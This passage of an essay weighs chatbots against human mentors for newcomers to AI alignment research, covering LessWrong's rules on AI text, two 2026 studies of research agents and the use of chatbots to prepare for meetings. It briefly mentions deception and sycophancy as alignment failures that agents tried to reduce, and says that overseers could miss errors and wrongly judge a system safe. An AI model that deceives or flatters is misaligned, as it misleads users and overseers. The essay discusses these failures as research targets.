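However, human criticism can be hard to get. Another user's theory fitted parts of eggsyntax's description, but the user half-believed that the warning didn't apply because the AI had only helped organise the reasoning. The user wrote to experts and never heard back, perhaps because the theory was bad, or because the experts were busy and the message looked like dozens of others.

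The flood of submissions has also led LessWrong to restrict what newcomers may post. First-time writers can't include any AI-written text. Established users have to add significant value of their own and vouch for everything, and the site suggests at least a minute of work for every 50 words. LessWrong later required writers to put AI text in labelled blocks, and extended its automatic rejection of suspected AI text from new users to approved ones. One critic complained that this will push good automated alignment research elsewhere. Beginners who want a human opinion can use a chatbot to look for holes in an argument, but they should write the post themselves, or it may be rejected before anyone on the forum can criticise it.

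### Can a model tell good research from bad?

A mentor's judgement matters most when a newcomer is choosing a project. No experiment seems to have compared chatbots with mentors on this, but two studies from the summer of 2026 tested whether AI agents can do research themselves.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. Those papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

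This test is demanding because the agents couldn't look up the finished paper and the graders knew the problem unusually well. But the graders may have preferred answers that resembled their own, and the sample was only two papers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is much more favourable to the agents. Their task was to invent ways of training a model to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, without losing much of its general ability. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

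The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because each human method was a single attempt while the agents' methods were their strongest, and eight hours is a short time to develop a research idea. Even so, a newcomer with a well-defined goal and a good benchmark might now get better suggestions from an AI agent than from many human researchers.

The two results are compatible. With a benchmark, an agent can score each change, so it can try many ideas and keep the best. Open questions have no such score, so someone has to decide what would count as progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many important tasks of this second kind. Human supervisors and agents could both miss an error in such work and wrongly conclude that a system was safe.

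When a newcomer asks Claude whether a research plan is sound, the plan may look convincing to both of them because neither has noticed what is missing. An experienced researcher might miss it too, and researchers disagree about which problems matter, so a mentor's verdict isn't conclusive either.

In both experiments, people chose the problem before the agents started, so neither study shows whether a model can pick a problem worth spending six months on. Doing research well is also a different skill from giving good advice about it, and many students have had famous supervisors who advised them poorly.

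Until better evidence exists, newcomers can ask a chatbot for something they can check. For example, asking "What result in the first two weeks would show that this project won't work?" gives them an experiment to run and something definite to discuss with a researcher, while asking "Is this an important problem?" invites a confident opinion.

### Getting an introduction

A chatbot can find out who has written on a topic, summarise their recent work and help draft an email. A commenter on eggsyntax's post recommended asking a language model for related work, partly because the people who wrote it are the ones to contact. The commenter suggested sending them a polite message that shows one or two brief things the newcomer has done and asks what to do next. The commenter also thought that working relationships grow from many small exchanges.

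A mentor's introduction is more persuasive than an email written with a chatbot's help, because the mentor knows the newcomer's work and risks some reputation by recommending it. A chatbot has no comparable reputation with the recipient. Chatbots also make polite, well-informed emails easy to write, so the recipient learns less about the sender from getting one. This probably makes a personal recommendation more valuable than it was before chatbots.

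Public work can partly replace a recommendation because it shows other people how someone thinks. Two months of private conversation with Claude might teach someone as much as two months of giving useful answers in EleutherAI's channels, but it would give no one else a basis for recommending them.

### People with no mentor

Comparing chatbots with experts can be unfair, because many newcomers have no expert to talk to. The PhD student had money and years of training and still had to advertise. Someone with a full-time job, poor English and no contacts in the field may email researchers and get no reply. A chatbot can help that person without matching a good mentor, as long as it is better than studying alone, which it probably is for explanations.

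Chatbots could also let experts help more people. Of the 17 teachers in the LearnLM trial, 14 said its most useful feature was letting them support several students at once. An alignment mentor could similarly let a chatbot answer a group's routine questions, then read the conversations for signs of confusion.

Better preparation may help even more. Suppose a researcher can spare a newcomer half an hour a month, and the two usually spend 20 minutes of it on definitions and background. If the newcomer covers that with a chatbot beforehand, they can discuss the newcomer's project for 30 minutes instead of 10. An engineer at Anthropic described a similar gain. Building something, arranging meetings about it and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but with Claude the engineer could do it all in one session of a couple of hours, while colleagues gave feedback.

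These benefits depend on the newcomer still seeking the meeting. A chatbot that answers the easy questions can leave more time for the hard ones, but it can also make the learner feel that no hard ones remain. The PhD student would be fairly unlikely to feel this way, because they had already noticed that something might be missing. That student could now work through the argument with a chatbot, write down its best answer, and ask a researcher what was wrong with that answer.
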